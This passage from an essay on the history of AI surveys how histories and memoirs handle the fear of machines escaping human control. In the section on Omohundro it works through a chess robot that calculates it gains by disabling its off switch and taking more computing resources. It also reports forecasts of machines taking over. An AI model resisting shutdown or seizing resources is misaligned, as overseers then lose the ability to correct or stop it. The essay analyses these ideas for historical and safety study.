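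Two other forecasts from 1993 relied more on trends. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium in March, argued from the acceleration of technology that people would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. In June, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power within the decade would make robots with the senses and movements of reptiles possible. A forecast about computer power is more useful than a comparison with a film because anyone can check it when the decade is over. But we can infer from computer power only what machines might be able to do and almost nothing about what they would try to do, so hardware trends would not have filled the gap in Crevier's chapter.

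Like McCorduck's golems, the name made the fear vivid but also easy to dismiss, because a sceptic could say that Crevier had got the idea from a film. But McCorduck used old tales to explain why people fear thinking machines, while Crevier used a recent one as shorthand for something he thought might happen.

The four questions have fairly clear answers for Crevier. The fear appears in his closing chapter, as part of a forecast. He raises it himself, and he has a technical doctorate and expects AI to work. In the colossus scenario the fear is of losing control, and in the Big Brother scenario it is probably a mixture of that and misuse. He responds by setting a happier future beside the bad ones and declining to choose between them. This is candid, but the chance of immortality in one future doesn't make extermination in another less likely.

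### Minsky in *The New Yorker*

Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 profile of Minsky brought AI to the readers of *The New Yorker*. Bernstein, a physicist on the magazine's staff, could follow technical explanations but was not part of the field. He remembered his subject fondly, as McCorduck did hers. In *Marvin Minsky*, an interview for the Web of Stories archive, he said he had very much enjoyed doing the profile and recalled that Minsky's house was full of gadgets.

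Bernstein had good reason to ask Minsky about machines outgrowing people, because Minsky had said in 1961 that it might happen "within our lifetime". Bernstein's recollection of the gadgets doesn't show whether he asked, or what Minsky answered. A magazine profile of one man would also be weak evidence of what the field as a whole feared. The profile appeared in the year Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, before American alarm about that project had led to a book.

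### *The Fifth Generation*: the danger of coming second

Feigenbaum and McCorduck published that book, *The Fifth Generation*, in 1983. McCorduck, a chronicler of AI, had earlier used Feigenbaum as a source, and she later dedicated her memoir to him as the "dearest of friends". He had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, so he stood to gain if readers took the book's advice.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry organised a ten-year project with the country's big electronics firms to build computers that could reason, draw conclusions and understand speech. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to respond with a project on the scale of the moon landing. They warned that the alternative was "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century".

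Feigenbaum and McCorduck did expect machines to surpass people in some ways. A passage of theirs, quoted in an Alicia Patterson Foundation article on AI, describes machines starting to produce knowledge, "often faster and better" than "the humans who taught them". They present this as good news, although the prospect of machines surpassing people is part of the fear of losing control.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck call the smart weapons of 1982 "extremely complex wind-up toys" compared with what was coming. They admire the Israeli air force for shooting down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any, which they credit largely to skilled human management of the battle, and add, "In the future, it can and will be done by computer." Forbin gave Colossus a similar job. They worry that the technology might "slip away to the Japanese or to anyone else", rather than that humans might be unable to overrule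 the computer.

Rivalry of this kind takes up space that an author could have given to another danger, and it also makes precautions look harmful. If the great risk is coming second, every precaution is a delay that helps the other side. Yet an uncontrollable machine would be just as uncontrollable if the winner had built it. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises*, complains that insiders and developers have told AI's history "most often from a narrowly American perspective", and cites McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* and Crevier. In *The Fifth Generation*, what counts as a danger depends largely on the national perspective.

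Feigenbaum and McCorduck did address one fear, that computers would dehumanise people. They wrote that, despite "gray warnings", the computer had not dehumanised anyone, and people were "just as obstreperously human as ever". They looked forward to a robot that would bathe and feed old people and never tire of their stories.

Joseph Weizenbaum was appalled, and objected in The New York Review of Books that the robot would be lying when it told old people that it enjoyed listening. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also imagined a newspaper that learned what made its reader angry, and Weizenbaum pointed out that it could pass the names of the people concerned to the police. He thought students in AI laboratories should understand that their work would very probably end up in weapons. He also disliked how Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote about each other in the third person ("Feigenbaum said affably"),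 because it let them present Feigenbaum as the man who had revolutionised computer science almost single-handed.

These are fears of dehumanisation and misuse. Weizenbaum called the ambition to match the whole range of human thought "absurd", so he had no reason to expect machines to surpass us. But one of his arguments does bear on control. He asked whether people would accept comfort and entertainment "in exchange for their right and responsibility to determine their own values", and he pointed to the millions of parents who already handed their children over to the television. His argument doesn't require machines to rebel or even to be clever. People could lose the ability to switch them off by gradually losing the wish to. A reader with Colossus in mind could easily miss this danger, though it is at least as believable as a computer sealed inside a mountain.

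### *The Brain Makers*: the danger of going broke

By 1994 the Fifth Generation project had faded, and so had most of the American companies that grew up alongside it. H. P. Newquist, a business reporter who had covered them, told their story in *The Brain Makers: Genius, Ego and Greed in the Quest for Machines that Think*. In his review, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, found the story lively within its limits and the technical explanations between poor and "inane".

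Newquist begins with Charles Babbage and the Dartmouth meeting, but in Moravec's view the real story starts when professors go into business. The people in danger in that story were investors and employees. The leading company was Symbolics, which sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. It did well for several years in the mid-1980s. Then Lisp became available on cheap general-purpose workstations, customers found they could write their own expert systems for less, and the market disappeared.

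Even when Newquist writes about the founders, he describes them as afraid of failing. Muehlhauser quotes him saying that the earliest researchers were haunted by the question of how anyone could make a machine think like a human without knowing how humans think.

Moravec's review doesn't mention machines escaping control, even at the end, where he predicts that machine intelligence will become commonplace in the coming decades. He calls this "a momentous transition" and expects it to go more slowly, thoughtfully and quietly than the party of the 1980s, adding, "At least, the neighbors hope so." This omission is some evidence, though not proof, that Newquist left the subject out, because Moravec had already written a book about robots and the future of human intelligence and was more likely than most reviewers to notice a passage on it. Moravec also complained that Newquist hardly looked at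 research laboratories, so Newquist could have missed worries that people voiced there.

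## The Quest for Artificial Intelligence: a participant's technical history

Nils Nilsson did much of the work he describes, whereas the chroniclers had to ask researchers about theirs. According to the short biography attached to *Routes to the Summit*, the abstract of a talk, he took a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958 and spent twenty-three years at SRI. There he co-invented A*, a search method later used to find routes on maps, and STRIPS, a program that makes plans. He also directed work on the robot Shakey. He chaired Stanford's computer science department from 1985 to 1990 and was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

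As one would expect from his career, Nilsson devotes most of the thirty-five chapters of *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* to programs and methods, because he believes nobody can appreciate the history without knowing roughly how the programs work. He also hopes researchers will find old ideas in the book that better technology has made workable. He discusses machines that surpass or threaten people mainly in the opening chapter on dreams, a section on critics in chapter 24, and the second half of the last chapter.

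### The dreams in chapter 1

Nilsson begins "with dreams – as all quests do". Many of his examples are also McCorduck's, such as the golden attendants of Hephaestus and the golems. He adds Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of a robot knight, and Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, exhibited in 1738, which could quack, eat grain and supposedly digest it. McCorduck sorted the legends into two attitudes and used them to explain why people were angry about AI, but Nilsson offers no explanation for that anger. He treats the legends as evidence that people have long wanted such machines, and soon moves on to the clues that might help someone build one.

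Some of the stories in the chapter are still frightening. *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", is about a factory that mass-produces artificial workers. Now and then one of them throws down its work and gnashes its teeth. "I won't reveal the ending", Nilsson writes, except to say that Čapek did not look eagerly on technology. By the end, the Robots have revolted and killed every human being but one. Nilsson probably just didn't want to spoil the play, but he ends up telling one of the best-known stories about losing control of artificial workers without mentioning the loss of control.

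Nilsson quotes a 1935 newspaper column in which Čapek refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the thought that rebellion could awaken in a machine's cogwheels. Čapek may have been objecting only to the idea of metal robots. As Nilsson has just explained, the factory in the play makes its Robots from a chemical substitute for protoplasm, so they have no cogwheels. The quotation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Čapek thought a robot revolt was nonsense.

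Isaac Asimov, the last dreamer in the chapter, did offer an answer to the fear of losing control. Tired of stories about destructive robots, he gave his own three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. A robot must therefore refuse an order it expects to lead to harm, so the laws put human safety ahead of human control. Nilsson lists them without comment, along with a law about protecting humanity that Asimov added afterward. He doesn't mention them when he discusses the problem of giving real machines good values, more than six hundred pages later.

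In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson opens with much the same dreams and then compares the history of AI to a mountain climb, with base camps, detours into green valleys, and a peak that may take another fifty years to reach. This cheerful comparison leaves little room for the question of control, because the dangers of a climb fall on the climbers and the mountain doesn't change once somebody has reached the top.

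### The critics in chapter 24

In *Speed Bumps*, his chapter on AI's critics and technical difficulties, Nilsson (2009) calls the critics "naysayers". The title suits his view that they slow the field down without changing its direction. Most of the critics he discusses argue that the mind is not a machine, or not a computer. Only the section "But Should We?" is about whether people ought to build AI if they can.

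In that section Nilsson says that, leaving aside warfare and other antisocial uses, he worries most about "the premature use of machines", meaning trusting them with a task before they are competent to do it. This is his answer to Weizenbaum, and it's a sensible one. It would not work as an answer to Lewis Thomas, whom Nilsson introduces next, because the danger Thomas sees in machines comes from their being so competent.

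Nilsson also asks why machines shouldn't make judgments if they could do so with as much "compassion and wisdom" as people. Few people would fear such a machine. But a machine might have a judge's skill without the compassion, and someone who shares Thomas's fear will want to know how it would acquire compassion.

Thomas called AI the "most profoundly depressing" of all ideas about the future of the human species. He imagined a mechanical brain that could look back over the past, predict the future accurately and make flawless plans for changing it. He was most appalled that such a brain would have wishes of its own and be "capable of feeling like doing one thing or another". He said he would spend all his days in protest if he thought this were coming, which suggests that he didn't expect it.

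Nilsson doesn't reply to Thomas there. He goes straight on to Roszak and argues against Roszak's claim that computers can never equal the mind, saying he knows of no credible evidence against the view that the brain is a kind of machine. He probably chose to argue with Roszak because Roszak made a claim that a researcher could dispute, while Thomas mostly described his own revulsion at the thought of AI succeeding.

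Nilsson's reply comes three pages later. He recalls that when he interviewed for a job at SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that working on neural networks could damage his reputation. He thinks concern for respectability has since pushed researchers away from human-level intelligence and towards modest aids to human thought. He says this is too bad, because an artifact with the abilities of the human brain would be a tremendous achievement, "well worth the risk". He is referring to the risk to a researcher's good name, though out of context the phrase looks like a remark about the risk to humanity.

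Later in the same sentence, however, Nilsson adds that the achievement would not be an "obscenity", "evil" or "hideous". The first word is Weizenbaum's and the other two are Thomas's, so Nilsson did have Thomas in mind. He rejects Thomas's verdict without discussing what the machines might do.

Between Thomas and this reply, Nilsson prints excerpts from letters written in January 1981 by leaders in computer science, whom he had asked about AI's achievements, weaknesses and prospects. Donald Knuth was intrigued that AI could do nearly everything that requires thinking but very little of what animals do without thinking. John Pierce said he had invented the slogan that AI is "real stupidity". Edsger Dijkstra thought the comparison of people to symbol-manipulating machines was typically medieval. Nobody in the excerpts worries that machines will take over. This is only mild evidence of what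 was on computer scientists' minds in 1981, because Nilsson had not asked about dangers and he chose which parts to print.

### Beyond the human level

In the last chapter, Nilsson predicts that people will someday build machines that match and exceed human intelligence. He believes that humans are machines, and that there will be economic and scientific reasons to build other machines that can do whatever we can. He expects *human-level AI* (HLAI), meaning machines that can do most of the things people need intelligence to do, probably this century. He calls the urge to replace expensive human workers "strong and irresistible". If he is right about that, nobody can avoid the danger of losing control by persuading people not to build the machines.

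Nilsson lets other writers describe what might follow. He quotes the 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion in which Good says that the first ultraintelligent machine will be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nilsson keeps that condition, which he could easily have cut, but he doesn't comment on it, and a reader in a hurry could take the passage as a promise.

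Nilsson then turns to Jack Schwartz, whom he calls a "sometime critic of AI". Schwartz made a similar argument in a 1987 encyclopedia article about AI's limits. He wrote that if people can create artificial intelligences at all, early successes could lead swiftly to "artificial superintelligences". These could explore scientific and engineering alternatives much faster than people, or make plans and act on them "with equally overwhelming speed". He argued that people's near-monopoly of higher intelligence had been one of the most basic facts of their history, so its end would create a new economics and a new sociology. Schwartz is a useful source because, as a critic of AI, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its prospects, yet he still thought that success would transform human society.

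Nilsson is cooler towards Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity. He finds some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" and leaves readers to judge for themselves. His example is the prediction that by 2045 machines will improve themselves in runaway cycles, after which technological progress will be "under the control of the machines". This plainly describes people losing control, but Nilsson presents it only as a bold forecast.

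Nilsson then mentions the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he says began in 2004 to confront "both the opportunity and the risk". The date is at least three years too late, since Yudkowsky was already writing about the institute's directors in 2001. Nilsson apparently had not followed its work closely.

The next section, "Controversies", does not include the danger of AI. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford think human-level AI is a poor goal because "human cognition is not in short supply". They also object to measuring progress by the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Two other people have bet $20,000 on whether a computer will pass it by 2029. Judging from Nilsson's selection, researchers in 2009 argued much more about whether human-level AI was possible, well defined or useful than about whether it was safe.

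### Nilsson's own questions

Nilsson, who has worked on AI for fifty years and expects it to succeed, finally raises the fear himself in the section on the possible consequences of human-level AI. He imagines superintelligent machines living among us and asks whether we will have built a social order that "will preclude these machines fighting us and each other". He also asks whether we can even define what it would mean for them to serve only socially acceptable goals.

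To show that others share these concerns, Nilsson quotes Schwartz again, but this second passage is mostly about other fears. One is that dictators, small oligarchies or predatory nations might misuse robot armies and police to hold power. Another, closer to dehumanisation, is that society might collapse into "self-destructive pure hedonism" once machines could do everything, and that people might come to see themselves as little more than primitive animals. Nilsson says that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro founded Self-Aware Systems "to confront these fears", but then reports an argument about neither dictators nor hedonism. He had linked Weizenbaum to Thomas in the same way in chapter 24.

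### Omohundro's argument, step by step

Nilsson's source is a lecture given at Stanford in October 2007. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) began with failures in ordinary software. An overflow error had destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million, and an error in a program for calculating radiation doses had killed eight patients in Panama. He concluded that people should not write software at all, especially where safety depends on it, and that programs should write and improve themselves. No such system existed yet, but at least five groups, including his own, were working on one. He was therefore warning about a technology that he was trying to build and that he hoped would make software more reliable.

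The argument begins with what self-improvement leads to. Economists describe a *rational agent* as having a utility function, U, which scores each possible future by how much the agent prefers it, and beliefs, P, about how likely each future is. For every action open to it, the agent works out:

expected utility of the action = sum, over all possible results, of P(result, given the action) × U(result)

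A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, sees what happens and revises its beliefs. A theorem descended from work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 shows that any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. After three swaps it holds the drink it started with and is three pennies poorer. A system that could inspect and rewrite its own program would try to remove faults of this kind, so Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become as close to rational as they can.

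Self-Aware Systems (2007) next describes how a rational agent pursuing its goal will be driven to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro later illustrated the danger with a chess robot. In a version with numbers invented here, the robot's utility is the number of games it will win from now on. If its owners switch it off, that number is zero. If it tries to disable the switch, it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and winning 100 more games, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 100 = 60. It will therefore try, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. It also has a reason to acquire a bigger computer, which would help it win more often, and its goal gives it no reason to respect the rights of the computer's owner.

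Omohundro's argument fills a gap in Crevier's Colossus scenario, which didn't make clear why a machine that diagnosed illnesses would turn against people. If Omohundro is right, the machine's goal hardly matters, because it will diagnose more illnesses if it stays switched on and has more computers. It also doesn't need to "feel like" doing anything, which was the part that appalled Thomas.

The argument has weak points. A program that solves one small problem and then stops has little use for extra resources. A machine might not understand what its off switch does, or might lose more by provoking its owners than by obeying them. The theorem shows only that irrational agents can lose resources, so someone still has to show that real systems will find and correct their own irrationalities. Pointing out that the fear is old or resembles a film doesn't settle which machines would have the drives,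 or how strongly.

A possible remedy is to lower the robot's utility whenever it defies its owners. With a penalty of 200, disabling the switch would be worth 60 − 200 = −140, and the robot would leave it alone. With a penalty of only 50, disabling the switch would still be worth 10, and the robot would do it. The builders therefore have to include the right values and give them enough weight. Omohundro described this as building in "wisdom". The examples Nilsson quotes from him are human rights, property rights and compassion, which he thought it "absolutely critical" to include at the beginning.

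Omohundro's work was still new when Nilsson was finishing his history. Omohundro gave his talk on "The Basic AI Drives" in March 2008 (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), and Nilsson put his book online the following year.

### Nilsson's reply and his happy ending

Nilsson summarises Omohundro's lecture in a few sentences and leaves out most of the reasoning. He says that AI systems will have "by design" the goals of being self-improving and rational, so a reader may wonder why the designers don't leave those goals out. In the lecture, self-improvement leads to rationality even if nobody asks for it.

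Nilsson adds that these characteristics "remind us of HAL 9000", the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew when two of them plan to disconnect it. Unlike Crevier with Colossus, he gives an argument before mentioning HAL, and that argument does not depend on the film. He also takes the argument seriously, going on to say that Omohundro "brings up valid concerns".

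Nilsson objects that people must first agree on what "human values" are, which "will be tough", because differences over values often lead to wars. This is an objection to the remedy, and it gives no reason to expect that the machines won't protect themselves and collect resources. If anything, it makes the problem more serious, because he expects the machines this century and doesn't say when he expects the agreement. One could answer that people who disagree about religion or property mostly agree that they don't want a machine to kill them, so a short list of shared values might be enough to start with. It is odd that Nilsson, an AI researcher himself, raises only the political difficulty. Even if everyone agreed about compassion, an engineer would still have to work out how to put it into a program, and Nilsson doesn't discuss how. The nearest he comes is a paragraph on Ronald Arkin,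 a roboticist who wanted to give military robots an "artificial conscience" and thought they might behave more ethically in battle than people do.

Nilsson then asks whether intelligent machines might own property, make art or be conscious. He says that whether they get legal rights "will be up to us humans", just as we have decided what rights to give corporations and children. If Omohundro's concerns are valid, however, humans might not get to make that decision.

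He raises the loss of control again, this time without superintelligence. People already depend on the internet, trading programs and weather models, which fewer and fewer of them understand. This puts us in "the precarious position of having to trust them". This version of the fear is modest and realistic, but he moves quickly to jobs. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares automation to a rising sea that floods one human task after another. Wages might fall too low to live on, but even a small part of the wealth the machines created should let people live comfortably.

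Nilsson ends his story "on that optimistic note", but his optimism is about money. It doesn't answer Omohundro, because people can live comfortably on the machines' wealth only if they can still claim a share of it.

After summarizing AI's methods, Nilsson returns to Aristotle, whom he quoted in the first chapter. Aristotle wrote that masters would need no slaves if tools could do their work on command or by perceiving the need themselves. Nilsson looks forward to a historian being able to report that we have such tools. He doesn't mention that the second kind of tool, unlike the first, might act without orders.

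### Counting the pages

The main text of the web version is 639 pages long, from page 19 to page 657. The table lists the main passages relevant to the fear of losing control, with their lengths to roughly the nearest quarter of a page.

| Where | Who voices it | Which fear | The author's reply | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, pp. 20–25 | Legends, Čapek, Asimov | Creations that get out of hand | Čapek's denial and Asimov's laws, without comment | 1 |
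| Chapter 24, p. 396 | Thomas | Loss of control | None there; later he denies that the goal is evil | 0.5 |
| Chapter 35, p. 647 | Good | Loss of control, in a condition | None | 0.25 |
| Chapter 35, pp. 647–648 | Schwartz, Vinge, Kurzweil, the Singularity Institute | Mostly being surpassed | He leaves readers to judge the singularity | 1.25 |
| Chapter 35, p. 652 | The author himself | Loss of control | He turns to what others have said | 0.25 |
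| Chapter 35, pp. 652–653 | Schwartz | Misuse and dehumanisation | He turns to Omohundro | 0.5 |
| Chapter 35, p. 653 | Omohundro | Loss of control | Valid, but people disagree about values | 0.5 |
| Chapter 35, p. 655 | The author himself | Dependence on machines that few understand | None | 0.25 |

The four passages directly about loss of control (0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 pages) total 1.5 of the book's 639 pages, or about 0.23 per cent. Vaucanson's duck, with a photograph of a modern copy, takes up about the same space. Everything in the table totals 4.5 pages, or about 0.7 per cent. The 639 pages include the notes after each chapter, but leaving those out would barely change the percentages.

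The count shows that a reader of the whole book would spend very little time on the subject. It also shows that the common impression of these histories fits this one badly, since only one of the 4.5 pages is in the chapter on legends. It can't show how worried Nilsson was. He gave his space to programs, and in 2009 there were hardly any programs for controlling a superhuman machine, so a much more anxious author with the same plan might not have written much more. The result also depends on what we divide by. Loss of control takes up three quarters of a page in the section on the consequences of HLAI, which is nearly a fifth of that section's roughly four pages. Length also doesn't measure quality, since half a page is enough for the gist of Omohundro's argument.

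### The search for friendliness

A short passage is easy to miss, and the index is little help, with an entry for golems but none for safety, risk or ethics. The forum post *Nils Nilsson's AI History* checks the book for *friendliness*, the forum's word for giving a powerful AI goals that are good for people. It cites the pages on the singularity and the opening of "But Should We?", concludes, "I think there's no mention of friendliness, even under other names", and asks whether anyone else has found one.

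Nilsson mentions the idea at least twice. On page 648, among the pages that the post cites, he describes a research institute whose mission was to foster "powerful and ethically positive" AI, but this is only a slogan. The passage on Omohundro, five pages later, contains the central idea that powerful systems will not support our values unless we build those values in from the start. The forum writer was therefore wrong to say that Nilsson leaves out the idea, although he doesn't use the term.

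Searching for the word "friendly" would have been misleading. Two pages before he mentions Omohundro, Nilsson calls some laboratory projects "HLAI-friendly", meaning they are likely to help bring about human-level AI.

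## Memoirs of the founding generation

A memoir is about its author, so it is more likely than Nilsson's technical history to include private worries. Three pioneers left accounts of themselves that bear on the fear of thinking machines. The longest is *Models of My Life* (Simon, 1991). Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, recalled his adult career in *I Am a Mathematician* (Wiener, 1956). I. J. Good wrote a short biography of himself in 1998, which the documentary filmmaker Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

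The four questions get different answers from each of them.

| Author | Where the fear appears | Who voices it | Which fear | The author's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | A chapter about his quarrels | Critics of AI, as he describes them | Loss of human uniqueness, which is closest to dehumanisation | He compares it to religion and declines to argue |
| Wiener | A chapter on his moral problems, and another on India | Wiener himself | Unemployment and misuse | He refuses military work and warns unions and managers |
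| Good, quoted by Barrat | A biography for an award ceremony | Good himself | Loss of control, ending in extinction | None, because he thinks nobody can prevent it |

### Simon on hurt pride

Simon was one of the "fathers" of AI and had a Nobel Prize in economics. The sociologist Sherry Turkle reviewed his memoir in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (March 1991) and judged that he had shaped the agenda of the human and social sciences as much as any one person. Given that standing, many readers probably accepted his explanation of why people were afraid of AI.

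Simon explains this in a chapter called "On Being Argumentative". He writes that he and Newell seldom answered their critics in print because they preferred "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist slogan that for them meant writing programs. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser asserted that computers could not respond to emotions or pursue several goals at once. Simon responded by publishing a model of how motives and emotions steer thinking. When two other researchers claimed that a computer scanning a chessboard could not grasp the relations between pieces as a master does, he and a colleague set out to refute them in the same way.

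This is an excellent way to answer people who think a machine will never do something, but it doesn't address the worry about what will happen when it does. A program that handles several goals at once weakens Neisser's argument, though it is unlikely to reassure someone who fears machines with goals of their own.

Simon discusses the fear most directly in a letter to his daughter Barbara, dated 21 May 1977 and reprinted in the memoir. She had asked him about Weizenbaum. He told her that the dispute mixed up three sets of questions: what AI had achieved and would achieve, what those achievements meant for society, and how people felt about intelligent machines. He thought facts could in principle settle the first two, although the effects on society would depend partly on how much AI achieved. He did not think feelings and values could be proved.

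Under this scheme, whether machines might escape human control is a question about their effect on society, and so a question of fact. This is more useful than McCorduck's "Hebraic attitude" because people can look for evidence to answer it. But Simon added that feelings had got in the way. Since the 1950s, he wrote, AI had aroused "strong fears, anxiety, and even anger" in some people, much as Darwin's theory had, because both made people anxious about "their own uniqueness, value, and worth".

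The comparison with Darwin explains hurt pride well, but not the fear of losing control. Victorians may have felt smaller when they learned that they shared ancestors with monkeys, but they were in no more danger than before. A machine cleverer than people would be something new, and it might act. Elsewhere in the chapter, Simon compares himself and Newell to Galileo, who had to persuade people that the Earth spins. That comparison has the same limit, because the Earth had been spinning all along.

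Simon named four critics in the letter: Taube, the mathematician Richard Bellman, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. He called the issues "essentially religious" for people like Dreyfus and Weizenbaum, and said one doesn't get far arguing with a man about his religion. McCorduck gave her conference talk about blasphemy the same year. She and Simon were friends, and either could have picked up the idea from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right.

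Simon's diagnosis is also hard to disprove, because it fits whatever the critic believes. He took Taube's and Dreyfus's doubts about thinking computers as a sign of anxiety about human uniqueness, but he could have said the same about somebody who was sure that computers would think and hated the prospect. All four critics he named had attacked AI's claims or its morals. They did not include Good, who had published his argument about runaway intelligence twelve years earlier and started from the opposite assumption, that AI would succeed completely. Simon did say that there had been many other critics and that he was listing those who got the most attention.

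He had a sharper complaint about Weizenbaum, whose book seemed to him to waver between three positions: that AI's claims were much exaggerated, that there was a danger they would come true, and that it was immoral to try to make them come true. A person can hold all three without contradiction. If a chemist boasts that he has made a new nerve gas, his neighbours may doubt that he has managed it yet, worry that he will, and think that he ought to stop trying.

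Simon also wrote that he understood some of the reasons why Weizenbaum, a refugee from the Nazis, was upset, "but not why he has fixated on computers". Simon treated Weizenbaum's focus on computers as a psychological puzzle. Weizenbaum had more ordinary reasons to think about them, because he had spent years working with computers and had watched people confide in ELIZA.

The letter is valuable because Simon wrote it to his daughter fourteen years before he published it. He had little reason to feign confidence with her, and what he told her matches what he told the public, so it is less likely that he was hiding a fear of the machines. The printed text has an ellipsis after Bellman's name, though, which suggests that Simon cut something before publishing it.

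### Wiener and the automatic factory

Simon's diagnosis fits Wiener badly, because Wiener had no wish to keep the human mind in a class of its own. He founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and named it after the Greek word for a steersman. The research that alarmed him also led him to describe a nerve fibre, in the memoir, as "a logical machine" whose later decisions depend on the outcome of earlier ones, which he says is essentially how a computing machine works.

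Wiener finished the memoir in February 1955, six months before the Dartmouth proposal, so he was not taking sides in the later quarrels over AI. He dates his moral difficulties to the autumn of 1944. He had concluded that fast computing machines would soon make an automatic factory possible. Such a factory could replace anyone whose job was to act as "an inferior sort of switching or decision device". He thought that if the change came haphazardly, it might bring the worst unemployment anybody had yet seen.

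A colleague then asked Wiener about his newer work for military purposes. Wiener wrote back that he wasn't certain he should share it with him, or even with the public, since he did not know whether he should let people use his ideas for guided missiles. Another colleague, who had a flair for journalism, suggested sending the letter to the *Atlantic Monthly*, and Wiener did. Meanwhile, he had promised a paper to a meeting on computing machines held jointly by Harvard and the Navy. He asked the organiser, Howard Aiken, to release him. Aiken crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programmes, and reporters wanted to know why.

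The bombing of Hiroshima deepened Norbert Wiener's worry about what people would do with machines, a danger that exists even when the machines do exactly what their users want. He argued that earlier great wars had needed the prolonged effort and consent of millions, but that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. He suspected that part of the pressure to use the bomb came from "the desires of the gadgeteer to see the wheels go round". He also thought that push-button warfare tempted people who were confident of their inventions and distrusted human beings.

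Wiener considered keeping his own work secret. He decided this was pointless because his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself" and other people would arrive at them anyway, perhaps with less concern for the social dangers. He wrote that he could not "get off the back of this bronco", so he would have to ride it.

Wiener's bronco stood for other people's research, which he couldn't stop, rather than for a machine out of control. He expected the automatic factory to do what its owners told it to, so he thought publicity would help. If workers and managers knew what was coming, they could plan for it together. Such planning would be much less useful against a machine that neither could control.

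Wiener went to the trade unions first. In the mid-1940s he met two union men, one of them a high official of the typographers' union, who were friendly but unwilling to pass his ideas on to their members. Later Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers gave Wiener's ideas space in his union's journals. Wiener also spoke to a management society in the winter of 1949 and to mechanical engineers in December 1952. He found the second audience much larger and far more concerned about the social effects. The engineers spent a good deal of time on how to turn factory workers with repetitive jobs into troubleshooters and junior engineers.

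By 1955 he was cautiously hopeful. He considered most of the work that automatic factories would take over "an inhuman sort of human labor". Fewer young Americans were willing to do it, and the armed forces were training many of them as technicians, who could learn to maintain the machines. During a lecture tour of India in the winter of 1953–54, he suggested that automatic factories might spare the country the misery of nineteenth-century Manchester, but he admitted that they might also cause worse evils than they cured, and that he did not know which would happen.

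In these later chapters, Wiener comes closest to describing a machine that looks after itself when he discusses the turtles, small automata built by the physiologist Grey Walter. When their batteries ran down, they could steer themselves to a hutch and recharge. Wiener, who had been working on a mechanical "moth" that steered towards light, treats the turtles as imitations of animal behaviour. Their search for electricity is a tiny version of the drive for resources that Omohundro would predict half a century later. But Walter had designed the behaviour deliberately, and anyone could stop a turtle by picking it up.

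### Good's change of mind

Good opened his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, so Barrat had always grouped him with optimists like Ray Kurzweil. After Good died in 2009, Barrat drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had been a professor of statistics, to ask his friends how he arrived at the idea.

One of them was Leslie Pendleton, who had become Good's assistant in 1980 and looked after his papers. She told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she couldn't remember the occasion until the last day of the visit. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society had given Good, then eighty-two, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He sent one in, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. Barrat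 thinks probably only Pendleton knew it existed, though somebody at the society must have received it.

Good wrote the biography playfully, in the third person. He quoted the opening of his 1965 paper, noted that he wrote it during the Cold War, and said he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he called people lemmings. He also expected man to build the *deus ex machina*, the god who arrives by stage machinery to save everyone at the end of a play, "in his own image".

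Barrat calls this a U-turn. Good did reverse his view of the outcome, but his reasoning about the machines hardly changed. In 1965 he had already said the benefits depended on the machine being docile, and by 1998 he seems to have stopped expecting anyone to wait for a docile one. He argued that governments and companies in different countries would each press on because the others would. Wiener had made a similar argument about the atomic bomb, that once the United States had used one, every rival was bound to want its own. Good had come to believe that international competition, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck had treated as a reason to hurry, would make the outcome bad.

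Good's original sentence meant that people might not survive without the machine. Read strictly, the new one means that people would not die out without the machine, which leaves open whether they would die out with it. The line about machines taking over removes most of the doubt, but people can lose control without becoming extinct, as Fredkin's idea of people as pets shows. Good was a statistician who liked to put numbers on beliefs, and according to a friend, he even raised his probability that God exists from zero to "point one". In the lines Barrat quotes, however, he only "suspects" and gives no number, so his one-word swap is better read as a joke than as a careful forecast.

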